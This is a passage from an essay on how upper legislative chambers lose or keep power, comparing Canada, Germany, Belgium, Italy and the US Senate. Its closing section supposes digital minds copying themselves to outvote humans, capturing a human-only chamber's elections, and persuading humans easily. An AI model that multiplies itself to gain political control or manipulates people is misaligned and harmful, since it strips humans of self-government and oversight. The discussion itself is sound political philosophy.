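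The ruling covered federal bills, so it did not settle what a province could do alone. Alberta has held votes for Senate nominees under its own law since 1989, and prime ministers have appointed some of the winners. One province's votes cannot give the whole Senate a mandate, but votes in several provinces could give it a partial one.

Term limits were harder for the Court because the amending rules do not mention them. The government said that Parliament alone could change anything not on the list of protected matters, and that nine years was close to the average time senators had served. The judges replied that the seven-province rule is the general one, and that Parliament can act alone only on changes that leave the Senate's basic nature and role intact, such as a change to its quorum. They reasoned that senators on fixed terms have to think about what comes next, so they are less free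 to speak about the government's bills than senators who are secure until 75. A very long term might be just as safe, but nobody can say exactly how long it would have to be, so the provinces had to share in the choice.

The argument is strongest against renewable terms, which had given New Zealand's Labour government control of its whole council by 1949. A single nine-year term removes senators' temptation to please the prime minister in order to be reappointed. But a prime minister who stayed in office for nine years could still appoint the whole Senate, which takes longer when senators serve until 75.

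The government also asked whether seven provinces would be enough to abolish the Senate. It argued that they would, because the seven-province rule covers the Senate's "powers" and the number of its members, and abolition merely reduces both to nothing. The Supreme Court of Canada answered that a rule about changing the Senate assumes that there will still be one. It added that abolition would change the amending procedure, because the Senate reviews amendments and the process would have "one less player" without it. Any change to that procedure requires the consent of all the provinces. Prince Edward Island, which has fewer than 200,000 people, can therefore block abolition if a majority in its legislature refuses consent.

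Canada's Supreme Court said that the Commons and seven provinces could make "significant changes" to the Senate's powers but could not remove them altogether. They could therefore reduce the Senate's veto to a short power of delay over the objections of the other three provinces, even though any one province could block the Senate's abolition.

*The Senate Reference* (2015), an article in the McGill Law Journal, accepts that the ruling makes major reform difficult, perhaps impossible, but argues that the alternative is worse, because a government that could reform democratic institutions alone could also make them less democratic. South Africa's government did that in 1955 and 1956. The Canadian judges considered how the bills would affect the institution, an approach closer to Justice Schreiner's dissent in the South African case than to the majority's view. But they also had a clearer text,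 because it named the method of selection.

### What independent appointments did

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government, elected in 2015, changed the Senate without amending the constitution. In 2016 it set up an advisory board to recommend appointees on merit, and Trudeau generally chose independents from its lists. He had already expelled Liberal senators from the party's parliamentary group in 2014. By 2019 most senators belonged to neither of the main party groups.

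The board differs from the proposed advisory elections because it gives senators no popular mandate, which was the Court's main concern. Otherwise, the Court's broad reading of "the method of selecting Senators" might rule out the board too, since it compiles lists for the prime minister as the elections would have done.

The Senate then amended many more bills. In the Parliament of 2015 to 2019 it changed more than 20 government bills, at least a fifth of those that reached it. In the previous Parliament, when Conservatives controlled both houses, it had changed hardly any. In 2019 senators made nearly 190 amendments to a single bill on environmental reviews of pipelines and other large projects, and ministers accepted 99 of them wholly or in part.

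Canadian senators rarely held out when the Commons rejected their amendments. In 2016 the Senate tried to extend assisted dying to people whose natural death was not "reasonably foreseeable". MPs rejected the change. The senators did not think it their place to insist, and passed the bill without it by 44 votes to 28. A Quebec court later struck down the restriction, and Parliament removed it in 2021.

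Independence was probably not the only reason for the extra amendments. The Senate's large Conservative group had reason to amend Liberal bills, and the Liberals had few loyal senators to resist it. Russell notes that conflict between two houses usually depends on the party balance, though legitimacy also matters for an appointed chamber like Canada's. The comparison with the previous Parliament combines the effects of independence and party balance. The number of amendments ministers accepted is better evidence for independence, because a government gains little from adopting its opponents' ideas and can more easily take advice from people it has chosen for their expertise.

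None of this has constitutional protection. A later prime minister could ignore the board and appoint party loyalists without anyone's consent. The seven-province rule prevents Parliament from giving voters a say in appointments but hardly limits the prime minister's choice.

### Germany protects participation but sets no amount

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, protects a few principles from any amendment. One is that the states take part "in principle" in making federal law. No majority can remove this protection, so it is stronger than any the Canadian Senate has.

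Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is also much vaguer than Article V of the US Constitution, which protects each state's equal vote in the Senate. Article 79(3) does not mention the Bundesrat or specify how many laws should need its consent. Amendments on these matters require two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat.

Most of the Bundesrat's power to block laws had come from a rule about administration. State officials carry out most federal laws, and any law that specified which offices they had to set up or what procedure they had to follow needed the Bundesrat's consent. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this requirement covered the whole law. For example, if a bill set higher standards for care homes and one clause prescribed the form that state inspectors had to fill in, the Bundesrat could block the standards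 because of that clause.

By the early 2000s, a little over half of German federal laws needed the Bundesrat's consent. Parties in opposition nationally often governed enough states to block the federal government's bills there.

The 2006 reform dealt with this by changing the administrative rule. The federal parliament can now prescribe procedures without the Bundesrat's consent, but each state can replace them with its own. If the federal law forbids the states to do so, it still needs consent. The care home bill would therefore no longer need consent, as long as states were free to design their own forms. The reform also introduced a consent requirement for laws that make the states pay for benefits or services to other people.

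The share of laws that needed consent fell to just under 40 per cent, about what the governing parties had aimed for. Russell's estimate of around half, for 2011, fits the years before the reform better. The Bundesrat can object to bills that do not need its consent, and the Bundestag can override an ordinary objection with an absolute majority. If two-thirds of the Bundesrat object, the Bundestag generally needs a two-thirds majority to override them.

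In return for what they gave up, the states gained sole power over prisons, shop opening hours, restaurants, public assemblies and the pay of their own officials. They could also depart from federal law on nature conservation, water management and university admissions, and the reform limited the federal government's ability to influence schools by funding them. The Bundesrat approved the package with 62 of its 69 votes.

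The trade gave state parliaments most of the new lawmaking powers, while the state governments that sit in the Bundesrat lost some of their influence over national policy. Those governments may have accepted it because each state can use its own powers alone, whereas a veto is useful only to a state that can find allies. The richer states had the most to gain because they could afford to set their own policies.

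The fall in the percentage overstates the loss of power, because a minor change in procedure counts as much as a major tax reform, and laws on taxes whose revenue goes to the states still need consent. But the permanent guarantee in Article 79(3) protects little in practice. It would presumably rule out a Bundesrat with no say at all, but it sets no minimum, so nobody knows whether 20 per cent would be enough. In 2006 the states were protected mainly by their ability to demand something in return for their votes.

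### Belgium's senators agree to shrink

Belgium's constitution has no permanent guarantee of this kind. Under Article 195, the ordinary route for amending it, Parliament first lists the articles open to change, and an election follows. The new houses can then amend those articles if, in each house, at least two-thirds of the members are present and at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour. The Senate can therefore block any reduction in its own power, but it has twice agreed to one.

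Until the 1993 reform, the Belgian Senate was the equal of the lower house and could bring down a government. From 1995, only the lower house could bring down a government or pass the budget. The Senate could still take up an ordinary bill and propose amendments within 60 days, but the lower house had the last word. The Senate kept an equal vote on constitutional amendments and on laws about the structure of the state. Russell placed the Senate in this form near the bottom of the scale.

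The 2014 reform further narrowed the Belgian Senate's work and ended the direct election of senators. The parliaments of the regions and language communities now supply 50 of the 60 members, and the parties choose the other ten. The Senate meets only about once a month, and it now has an equal vote with the lower house on little besides the constitution and the structure of the state.

Both reforms were part of larger settlements that moved powers from Belgium's national government to its regions and communities. Party leaders negotiated them, and senators voted with their parties. The regions also had less need for the Senate to represent them as their own parliaments gained power. The Senate now has more members from regional parliaments than it did when it was strong, but it decides far less.

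In 2026 Belgium's Parliament took the first formal step towards abolishing the Senate. The government needed to change Article 195 of the constitution before it could put abolition to a vote. The Senate agreed to the change, and a committee of the lower house backed it by a broad majority, according to *Abschaffung des Senats* by BRF, the public broadcaster of Belgium's German-speaking community. The full lower house approved it by a two-thirds majority at the beginning of July, BRF's *Nächster Schritt zur Abschaffung des Senats* reported.

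Almost all the governing parties' MPs voted for it, along with three Flemish opposition parties: the liberal Anders, the green Groen and the far-right Vlaams Belang. The French-speaking socialists, greens and DéFI voted against. Eleven MPs, mainly from the far-left PTB, abstained.

The text that would abolish the Senate must still pass a committee and the full house in both chambers. It does not seem to have done so by early December 2026, so the Senate still exists.

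One of the abstainers, Luc Frank, is a German-speaking MP from a governing party. The German-speaking community, which has about 80,000 people, has one reserved seat in the Senate, its only guaranteed representation in the national parliament. Prime Minister Bart De Wever said he was confident of a compromise if everyone kept their promises. The community depends on such promises because the larger groups decide whether to abolish the Senate, and it cannot stop them.

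### Italian voters keep a Senate that senators had voted to weaken

Italy's two houses have equal powers, and a government needs the confidence of both. Matteo Renzi's centre-left government proposed to end this in a constitutional reform that Parliament passed in April 2016. The Senate would have shrunk from 315 elected members to 100, of whom 95 would have been regional councillors and mayors. It would have lost the power to bring down a government. It could have proposed changes to most bills, but the lower house would have had the last word. The Senate would have kept an equal vote on constitutional amendments and a few other kinds of law.

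The senators approved this plan in January 2016 by 180 votes to 112. As in Belgium, the need for the chamber's consent gave it little protection, because many members put their party or the government's survival ahead of the institution. But Article 138 of the Italian constitution allows a referendum on a reform unless two-thirds of the members of each house support it on the second vote, and 180 votes fell far short of two-thirds of the Senate. A fifth of the members of either house, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand the referendum, which has no minimum turnout.

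On 4 December 2016, 59 per cent of Italian voters rejected the reform, on a turnout of about 65 per cent. Most of them were probably not defending the Senate. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost, and this turned the vote into a judgement on him and united opponents who agreed on little else. The no vote was especially high in the south and among young people, who had suffered most from unemployment. Polls early in the year, when the government was more popular, had shown the reform ahead.

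The plan itself also drew serious objections. A new electoral law would have guaranteed the winning party a majority in the lower house, so weakening the Senate would have removed an important check at the same time. Critics added that part-time senators with jobs in local government would have little time for national laws. Voters also had to accept or reject the whole package, including changes to the regions' powers.

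Two other Italian referendums help to separate these explanations. In 2006 about 61 per cent rejected a reform by Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government that would have weakened the Senate and strengthened the prime minister. In 2020 about 70 per cent approved a cut in the number of MPs and senators, which reduced the elected Senate from 315 to 200 members but left its powers alone. Voters therefore rejected major changes to the Senate's powers from both left and right, but accepted a reduction in its size alone. Three votes are too few to prove a preference, especially as nearly all the parties supported the 2020 reform, but they do not suggest that Renzi's reform failed only because he was unpopular.

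A referendum is thus a useful protection against a government acting without wide support. Irish voters also kept their Senate in 2013, by 51.7 per cent, although the government had campaigned to abolish it. But Denmark's voters approved abolition, and Italy's rule, unlike the New South Wales rule upheld in *Trethowan*, does not require a referendum if two-thirds of each house agree.

### Seats, powers and selection

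| | Who can refuse a change | Seats | Powers | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Four provinces, or provinces with more than half the population; any province for abolition | Provinces' shares protected | Veto kept | Still the prime minister's choice, with a board since 2016 |
| Germany | A third of either house, with a permanent ban on ending the states' participation | Unchanged in 2006 | Fewer laws need consent | State governments, as before |
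| Belgium | A third of either house | 71 from 1995, then 60 | Equal house, then narrow remit | Direct election ended in 2014 |
| Italy | Half of either house, or voters if a referendum is held | 315, then 200 elected members | Equal house throughout | Direct election kept |

Canada's is the only one of the four constitutions whose amending rules specifically name the upper chamber's seats, powers and selection. This mattered in 2014 because the government was trying to change how senators were selected without amending the text on their appointment. The other three constitutions require much the same majority for all three matters, so a government with enough votes can change them together, as Belgium's did in 2014.

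Whether an upper chamber's written protections held depended less on the size of the required majority than on who held the votes. Belgium's two-thirds rule is stricter than Italy's absolute majority, but the Belgian parties could meet it because they had agreed on a wider settlement and their senators followed them. In Canada and Italy, party leaders could not secure the consent of the provinces and the voters, who were outside the national parliament. Germany's states were also independent of the federal government, but they could gain from a trade and accepted one in 2006.

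## The US Senate's protected seats and unprotected powers, 1981 to 2026

Canada's amending rules cover the Senate's powers, the provinces' shares of seats and how senators are selected. Article V of the US Constitution specially protects only the states' shares of seats, by providing that no state, without its consent, "shall be deprived of its equal Suffrage in ...". Wyoming, with about 579,000 people in 2021, therefore has the same two votes as California, with about 39.2 million. The law professor Vicki Jackson complains about this disparity in *Change the Senate*.

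The number of Senate votes each state has will probably never change under the present Constitution, because the small states would have to consent. American lawyers have disagreed since at least 1930 about whether the Senate's powers are protected in the same way. People often conclude that nothing about the Senate can change. A syndicated column in the Jewish World Review, for example, argued this in August 2026 on the grounds that the small states' consent was "never going to be granted".

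### What the small states asked for

On 15 September 1787, the last working day of the convention that wrote the Constitution, Roger Sherman of Connecticut said he feared that three-quarters of the states might abolish a small state or take away its equal vote in the Senate. He moved to protect each state's equality in the Senate and its "internal police", meaning its control over its own affairs. James Madison objected that every state would then want a special exemption, and the motion failed by eight states to three. Sherman next moved to strike out Article V altogether, and only two states supported him.

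Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania then proposed the equal-suffrage clause on its own. Madison attributed this to murmurs among the small states, and noted that nobody spoke or voted against it. Douglas Linder's *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?* (Arizona Law Review, 1981) recounts this history.

The episode slightly supports the narrow reading of the clause. The delegates considered a broader guarantee and rejected it, and nobody seems to have asked for one that covered the Senate's powers. But Morris's motion passed without debate, so no delegate explained what he thought an equal vote would be worth in a Senate without powers.

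The clause allows some large changes. Robert Natelson, a retired law professor, explains in the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* (2025) that every state could have one, three or ten senators, as long as all had the same number. He lists as an open question whether an amendment could move the Senate's powers to the House of Representatives, or abolish the Senate.

Article V's equal-suffrage clause does not expressly forbid its own repeal, so reformers have suggested one amendment to delete it and a second to give large states more senators. Froomkin and Froomkin include this among their options in *Saving Democracy from the Senate* (2024). Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, says most commentators treat the clause as protecting itself, since it would be pointless otherwise. The official commentary *Amending the Constitution* also rejects the two-step method, because a state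 would still lose its equal vote without consenting. In the hunting case, Lord Nicholls made much the same argument about bills to prolong a British Parliament. It is at least as strong here, because the American clause protects a state's equal vote whatever procedure is used to remove it.

### The case that only the votes are safe

The argument that the Senate's powers are open to amendment has three steps.

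1. Article V lists the subjects that an amendment cannot touch. Under an old rule of interpretation, which Natelson uses against other supposed limits, a list of exceptions implies that there are no more.
2. The Senate's powers are not on the list.
3. If an amendment moved a power to the House, every state would still have two senators with one vote each. No state would have lost anything that another state had kept.

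Some lawyers take the third step further and say that even abolishing the Senate would satisfy the equal suffrage clause. According to Suber, Blewett Lee argued in 1930 that the clause would then have nothing left to apply to. The law professor Sanford Levinson told a writer for Campus Progress that no suffrage for any state would meet the formal requirement of equality, "none for anyone". The writer, who excerpted the article in The American Prospect, had asked several constitutional experts and found that they disagreed.

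Linder rejects the reading that abolishing the Senate would preserve equal suffrage because every state would have zero votes, but he agrees that an amendment could abolish it. In his view, the framers' general belief that a constitution should be flexible was more basic than their specific belief about Senate votes, and they wrote the clause to stop large states from reducing the political weight of small ones. He therefore thinks an amendment that reorganised the government for some other reason would be valid, even if it abolished the Senate.

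Under Linder's test, an amendment that gave some states more senators than others would be void whatever its motive, but the validity of an amendment that reduced the Senate's powers would depend on why it was adopted. For example, Congress and the states could take away the Senate's power to approve treaties because they thought 100 people were too slow to deal with foreign governments, but not because senators from small states kept defeating treaties that most Americans wanted. Linder admits that the intentions of hundreds of legislators are hard to establish, but points out that American courts already look for a discriminatory purpose in some cases about equal treatment.

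### The Epps amendment

Garrett Epps, the legal affairs editor of the Washington Monthly, published a complete draft amendment there in 2022. He had considered a law school classmate's suggestion of an amendment declaring that "equal suffrage" means "proportional to population", but thought judges might strike it down. His own draft keeps two elected senators for each state, with one vote each, but takes away almost all their powers. His model is the House of Lords after the Parliament Acts.

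| Subject | Constitution now | Epps's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Both houses must agree | House alone passes them; Senate has five days to object |
| Where bills start | Either house, except tax bills | House only; Senate may recommend measures |
| Judges and senior officials | Senate consents | House consents; Senate may ask for reconsideration |
| Treaties | Two-thirds of senators present | House consents |
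| Impeachment | House accuses, Senate tries | House does both, with two-thirds to convict |
| Constitutional amendments | Two-thirds of each house proposes | Two-thirds of the House, which must vote again if the Senate disagrees within ten days |
| Votes for president in the electoral college | One for each representative and senator | One for each representative |
| No majority in the electoral college | House chooses the president, with one vote per state; Senate chooses the vice president | House chooses both, with one vote per member |
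| Dispute over whether a president is fit to serve | Two-thirds of both houses | Two-thirds of the House |

One further clause keeps the vice president as the Senate's presiding officer, with a tie-breaking vote. Another requires a prompt election whenever a seat falls vacant, which would end the temporary appointments that governors now make.

A voting rights bill that passed the House by 230 votes to 205 would currently die if the Senate did nothing. Under Epps's draft, it would go to the president and the Senate on the same day. A Senate majority could publish its objections within five days, but the president could still sign the bill. The draft does not state outright that the president could do so, but Epps's summary says the Senate's agreement "would not be necessary". If the president vetoed the bill, two-thirds of the House could override the veto without the Senate.

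Epps's proposal would leave the Senate far weaker than its British model, the House of Lords, which can still delay most bills and veto a few measures. Epps's Senate could only give advice, like Botswana's House of Chiefs. The House would both bring and judge impeachments, so a party with two-thirds of its seats could remove a president alone. A reformer who wanted only to stop the Senate from blocking bills would not need to move impeachment trials to the House.

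A columnist quoted in Outside the Beltway's *On Senate Reform* proposed a similar trade. State legislatures would again choose senators, a power they lost in 1913, but senators could no longer introduce or veto legislation. The Senate could therefore no longer protect state governments.

### Is a vote that decides nothing still suffrage?

Linder himself stated the best reply to all these plans. "No suffrage at all is not 'suffrage,'" he wrote, and there is nothing equal about denying it to large and small states alike. He was discussing abolition, but the objection also applies to a Senate that can only give advice. The small states wanted equal votes because the Senate could block measures. Scott Bowman concluded in 2004, according to Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, that people understood the clause as a way to keep small states from being powerless against more populous ones. Madison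 described the equal vote in 1788 as a protection for the sovereignty that the states had kept, and it cannot protect that sovereignty in a Senate that decides nothing.

James Heaney's *Replacing the Seventeenth Amendment* is blunter about the professors' workarounds. Heaney grants that some rest on plausible readings of the plain text, but thinks they violate the clause's intention so obviously that nobody should try them. He also wants to change the Senate, by cutting it to one senator per state and having the upper houses of the state legislatures choose the senators.

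Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that courts have rejected every attempt to read more into the clause than equal votes. When the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote in 1920, opponents in Maryland, which had refused to ratify, argued that the state had lost its suffrage because voters it had not authorised would now choose its senators. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), and Justia's *Amendment of the Constitution* describes the Court as "brushing aside" such arguments. Opponents had made a similar argument against the Fifteenth Amendment, which gave the vote to Black men. These cases settle that a change in who elects senators is not a loss of suffrage. They are not very relevant to Epps's draft, because in each a Maryland senator's vote still decided as much as before.

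The narrow reading is therefore convincing for an amendment that moves one power. The Senate could lose its role in approving treaties, or even its veto over budgets, and each state would still have an equal vote on important matters. Epps's amendment is harder to defend because it moves almost all the powers. His senators would still vote on resolutions and requests, which may satisfy the word "suffrage", but Article V would then guarantee Wyoming an equal vote only on advisory measures. Somewhere between these two cases, an amendment would take away so much that the guarantee became empty, but Article V does not define that point. Germany's guarantee that the states take part in lawmaking "in principle" also leaves the limit undefined.

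Epps's amendment might fail Linder's test as well. Epps starts by complaining about the distortions that equal representation causes, and he calls the rule that protects it "a constitutional obscenity". Two of his clauses also have little to do with the Senate's work. One would raise the ratio of California's electoral college votes to Wyoming's from 18 to 1 (54 votes to three) to 52 to 1. The other would end the rule that gives each state one vote when the House chooses a president. Article V protects neither of these small-state advantages, because neither is a vote in the Senate, but a judge looking for a motive would notice that both changes reduce small states' influence.

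The states that adopted the amendment would matter more than the person who wrote it, though, and many of them would have to be small. Ratification takes 38 states, so even if all of the 25 largest agreed, at least 13 of the 25 smallest would have to join them. It would be hard to call that an attack by the large states on the small. The 12 or fewer states that refused could still argue that the clause protects each of them separately, since it requires the consent of the state that loses its vote.

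Nobody knows whether judges would enforce the clause in such a case. The Supreme Court has never struck down a constitutional amendment because of its content. In *Dodge v. Woolsey* (1855), it called the clause a permanent exception to the amending power, but only in passing. Linder thinks courts should void an amendment that breaks the clause, though he concedes that doing so might push reformers towards writing a new constitution. Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, argue that the success of a disputed amendment has not depended mainly on whether its supporters followed the rules. If 38 states had ratified Epps's amendment, a court would be under great pressure to accept it.

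### Could the states protect the powers too?

A small state worried by these changes might ask for a permanent guarantee of the Senate's powers, like the one for states' equal votes there. The nearest precedent dates from 1861, when Congress tried to prevent civil war by proposing an amendment that would have barred later amendments from letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Senator Stephen Douglas said it would be as sacred as the equal-votes clause. Senator James Mason of Virginia replied that it would be only as sacred, since three-quarters of the states could undo either. Three states ratified the proposal before the war made it irrelevant.

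Linder argues that such an amendment could not bind later generations, because Article V does not include a power to create new limits on itself. If he is right, the states could guarantee the Senate's powers, but 38 states could still repeal the guarantee. Those powers already have that much protection, so the guarantee would add nothing except perhaps a political obstacle.

### Getting past the Senate and the states

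Besides the legal objection, Epps's plan faces a practical one, because 67 senators would have to agree to become mere advisers if every senator voted. The only way around them is the kind of convention that state legislatures demanded before 1913, and 38 states would still have to ratify whatever it proposed.

Thirteen states are therefore enough to stop an amendment. Liberal Currents' *Fixing Article V* calculates that the thirteen could have a combined population of only 15 million, against more than 300 million in the states that wanted the change. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* suggests that the US Constitution may be the hardest in the world to change. According to The New Republic, both houses last approved an amendment by two-thirds in 1978. It would have given the people of Washington, D.C., voting members of Congress, but too few states ratified it. The Equal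 Rights Amendment, on equality between the sexes, needed 38 ratifications and got 35 in its first five years.

Epps admits that the obstacles are insurmountable for now, but he answers that people also thought the Senate would never agree to direct election until it did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Seventeenth Amendment let senators keep all their powers, and many already owed their seats to voters since states had changed their own practice. No state can test removing the Senate's vote on federal bills, and senators would gain nothing by agreeing to lose it.

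There is a way to get round the small states that needs no amendment at the start. Sheila Kennedy, in *An Immodest “Modest Proposal”*, discusses an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review that proposed admitting new states in order to amend the Constitution. Congress admits states by ordinary law, and each new one brings two senators and one more vote on ratification. The number needed depends on how many states resist:

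- If 13 of the 50 states opposed an amendment, two friendly new states would be enough to ratify it, because 39 is three-quarters of 52.
- If 25 states opposed it, the reformers would need 50 new ones, to make 75 out of 100.
- If 50 senators opposed it, 25 new states would bring the supporters to 100 out of 150, which is the two-thirds needed to propose it.

Admitting new states to enlarge the Senate would resemble what South Africa's government did in 1955, when it used an ordinary majority to enlarge that country's Senate until the government had a two-thirds majority. Article V does not prevent this, because every state would still have an equal vote. But the existing Senate would have to pass the law admitting the new states, and the majority would also have to end the minority's power to block the bill.

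### What the minority lost

The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators stop a bill that a majority supports, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. The New Republic notes that the filibuster comes from the Senate's constitutional right to make its own rules. Article V therefore does not protect it, and the Senate has reduced it several times without an amendment.

On paper, the filibuster has a kind of double entrenchment, because the written rules require two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a rule change. In practice, a simple majority can get round this. The majority leader claims that a simple majority is enough to end debate on some kind of question, and the presiding officer applies the written rule and rejects the claim. The leader then appeals to the full Senate, which can overturn the ruling by a simple majority. If it does, the new precedent overrides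 the written rule.

Democrats used this method on 21 November 2013, when a vote of 52 to 48 let a simple majority end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. On 6 April 2017 Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees by the same margin, and the Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day. In September 2025 Republicans set another precedent that let the Senate confirm lower-level executive nominees in groups. It confirmed 48 with one vote that month and 107 with another in October. The procedure did not cover judges or cabinet members.

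In all three cases the Senate as a whole kept its right to refuse a nominee, and 51 senators could still do so. The minority lost its ability to block nominees, or at least to force several hours of debate on each confirmation. That minority is a political party, not a group of small states, since the 41 senators who sustain a filibuster can come from California and New York as easily as from Wyoming and Vermont.

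Group confirmation comes closest to weakening the chamber itself. A senator with doubts about one of 107 nominees has to persuade the leaders to leave that person out or vote against the other 106 too. Committees still examine nominees one at a time, so the main loss is time and attention on the floor. This loss matters most when the president's party controls the Senate, because its leaders then have little reason to slow confirmations down.

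### What the Senate lost to the president

Congress has also given presidents powers by law and found them hard to take back. It used to write conditions into these laws that let one or both houses cancel a president's action by a simple vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can do this only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The president can veto a measure that takes a power back, and 34 senators, or just over a third of the House, can then sustain the veto.

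The power over war is the clearest example. In February 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45 to stop President Trump from using force against Iran without permission from Congress. The House agreed, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and in May the Senate's vote to override him, 49 to 44, fell well short of two-thirds. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a similar resolution. Six days later two Republicans changed sides, and Vice President Vance cast the deciding vote to drop it. The first resolution failed because, under Chadha, the president could veto it, while the second lost its Senate majority before it could reach him.

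The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, but in 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 law about economic emergencies. In October the Senate voted by 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind the global tariffs, but the House did not act. The Supreme Court ended the tariffs in February 2026, when it held by six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling returned a power to Congress as a whole. Trump announced a replacement the same day under a 1974 trade law, which limits such tariffs to 15 per cent and to 150 days unless both houses agree to extend them.

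The Court was less helpful to Congress over money it had voted to spend. Under a 1974 law, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending and withhold the money for 45 days while it decides. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The financial year ended on 30 September, so if Congress did nothing, the money would expire before the 45 days were over. On 26 September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the tactic was lawful, but the deadline for spending the money passed four days later.

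In July 2025 Congress itself agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mainly for foreign aid and public broadcasting, and the Senate passed the bill by 51 to 48. Spending bills normally need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but the 1974 law exempts cancellations, so the minority could bargain for spending in March and lose it in July. The minority lost in this case, but the Senate as a whole had used its own power, whereas in August the president bypassed it.

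Presidents can also avoid the Senate's vote on appointments by leaving temporary officials in place. A 1998 law usually limits acting service to 210 days and restricts who can serve. In 2025 the administration used a series of titles to keep Alina Habba, a former lawyer for Trump, in charge of federal prosecutions in New Jersey without confirmation. A federal appeals court ruled in December that she was serving unlawfully, and she resigned a week later. The Senate's power survived in this case because criminal defendants could challenge her authority, whereas few people outside government can sue over a war or an unspent grant.

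In most of these disputes, the Senate had legal ways to resist the president that its majority chose not to use. It could have refused to confirm other nominees or held up bills the president wanted until he released the money. Senators from the president's party had little reason to do so, and the 2020 study of tariff and treaty votes suggests that direct election had already made senators more willing to defer to presidents. Article V, which guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate, did not protect the Senate here because every state still had its two votes.

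## A chamber reserved for humans among digital minds

Upper chambers have protected peers, states, regions and language groups. A future one might have to protect humans in general, if they come to share a country with digital minds, which run on computers and may have moral or political claims of their own. Nobody knows whether any AI system has such claims today, but philosophers have begun to ask what would happen to democracy if later systems did.

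### Why equal votes would not protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that digital minds could quickly outnumber humans. Anyone with the hardware could copy a digital mind exactly, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and many years to reach voting age. If each digital mind's vote counted the same as a human's, digital minds would soon control the government, including welfare payments and property rules.

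Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives the vote to 1,000 digital minds, and their number doubles every month. They would outnumber the human voters after 14 months and make up 99 per cent of the electorate after 20. If seats in a 500-member lower house were proportional to votes, humans could then elect about five members.

Giving digital minds smaller votes would need a justification, and it might not help much. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers whether AI systems with a 15 per cent chance of being persons should each get 15 per cent of a vote. It concludes that such votes "could still wreak havoc" if the systems were numerous. With this discount, humans in the imaginary country would lose their majority only three months later.

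Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking for rules that humans would accept for themselves. If people could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their constitutions to stop anyone from winning elections by buying the most clones. For example, anyone who made copies might have to share one vote with them, so 1,000 original minds would have 1,000 votes between them however many copies they made. The rule is harder to apply to minds that a company trains separately or alters slightly, because it is unclear whose vote they should share.

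Bostrom and Shulman (2023) return to this problem in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims. They write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, to reduce the incentive to make them.

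### What the two papers offer humans

Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend a special privilege for humans. A theory that bases justice on bargaining might give humans a large share while they are powerful, though that defence would weaken as their power did. Communities might also be entitled to favour their own members, as states favour their citizens over poorer foreigners. But if this is because people owe more to those who take part in their social lives, the same favour would extend to digital minds that work as advisers or personal assistants. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

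Their own compromise divides resources instead of votes. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and those digital minds the rest. They think the last option could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. The later paper mentions a more generous minimum, with present-day humanity controlling about 10 per cent of accessible resources and wealth, but says the case for it is weaker.

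*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, replies that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why such a small share would be nearly as good. Shulman and Bostrom also worry that an equal basic income, shared with a growing number of digital minds, would fall below what humans need to survive. The critique answers that fairness does not require the state to pay everyone equally. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good answer about income, but it does not transfer easily to votes, because humans may cost more to keep alive than digital minds without needing more votes.

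Neither paper proposes a legislative chamber for humans. Nobody seems to have published a plan for one, or for a human veto over laws or a fixed human share of votes. The best available guide to how such a chamber might fare is therefore an analogy with existing upper chambers.

### A charter that guarantees only seats

Suppose the imaginary country adopts a charter under which every member of its upper house must be human, and nobody may ever amend that clause. The house has 100 members and begins with an absolute veto, but ordinary law sets its powers and how voters elect it. The house could lose its power in any of the following ways without a breach of the charter.

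The human members might trade their veto for generous welfare payments and a power to delay bills for two years. In the extreme case they would keep only a right to object, as US senators would under the Epps amendment. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. Two years would feel like 2,000 to a mind running 1,000 times faster, so even a modest delay would cause resentment.

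Once the lower house can pass bills alone after a two-year delay, it can use that power to cut the delay to a month, much as the House of Commons used the Parliament Act 1911 to pass the Parliament Act 1949.

**Digital minds could choose the human members.** The charter specifies who can sit in the house but not who elects them. A new law could let every resident vote, and if 99 per cent of the electorate were digital, it could pick the humans it preferred. South Africa's government won its two-thirds majority in a similar way, by changing how senators got their seats. Even if only humans voted, candidates might need money from digital donors, and members might need digital advisers to explain the bills. Bostrom and Shulman also think powerful AI systems might find humans easy to persuade.

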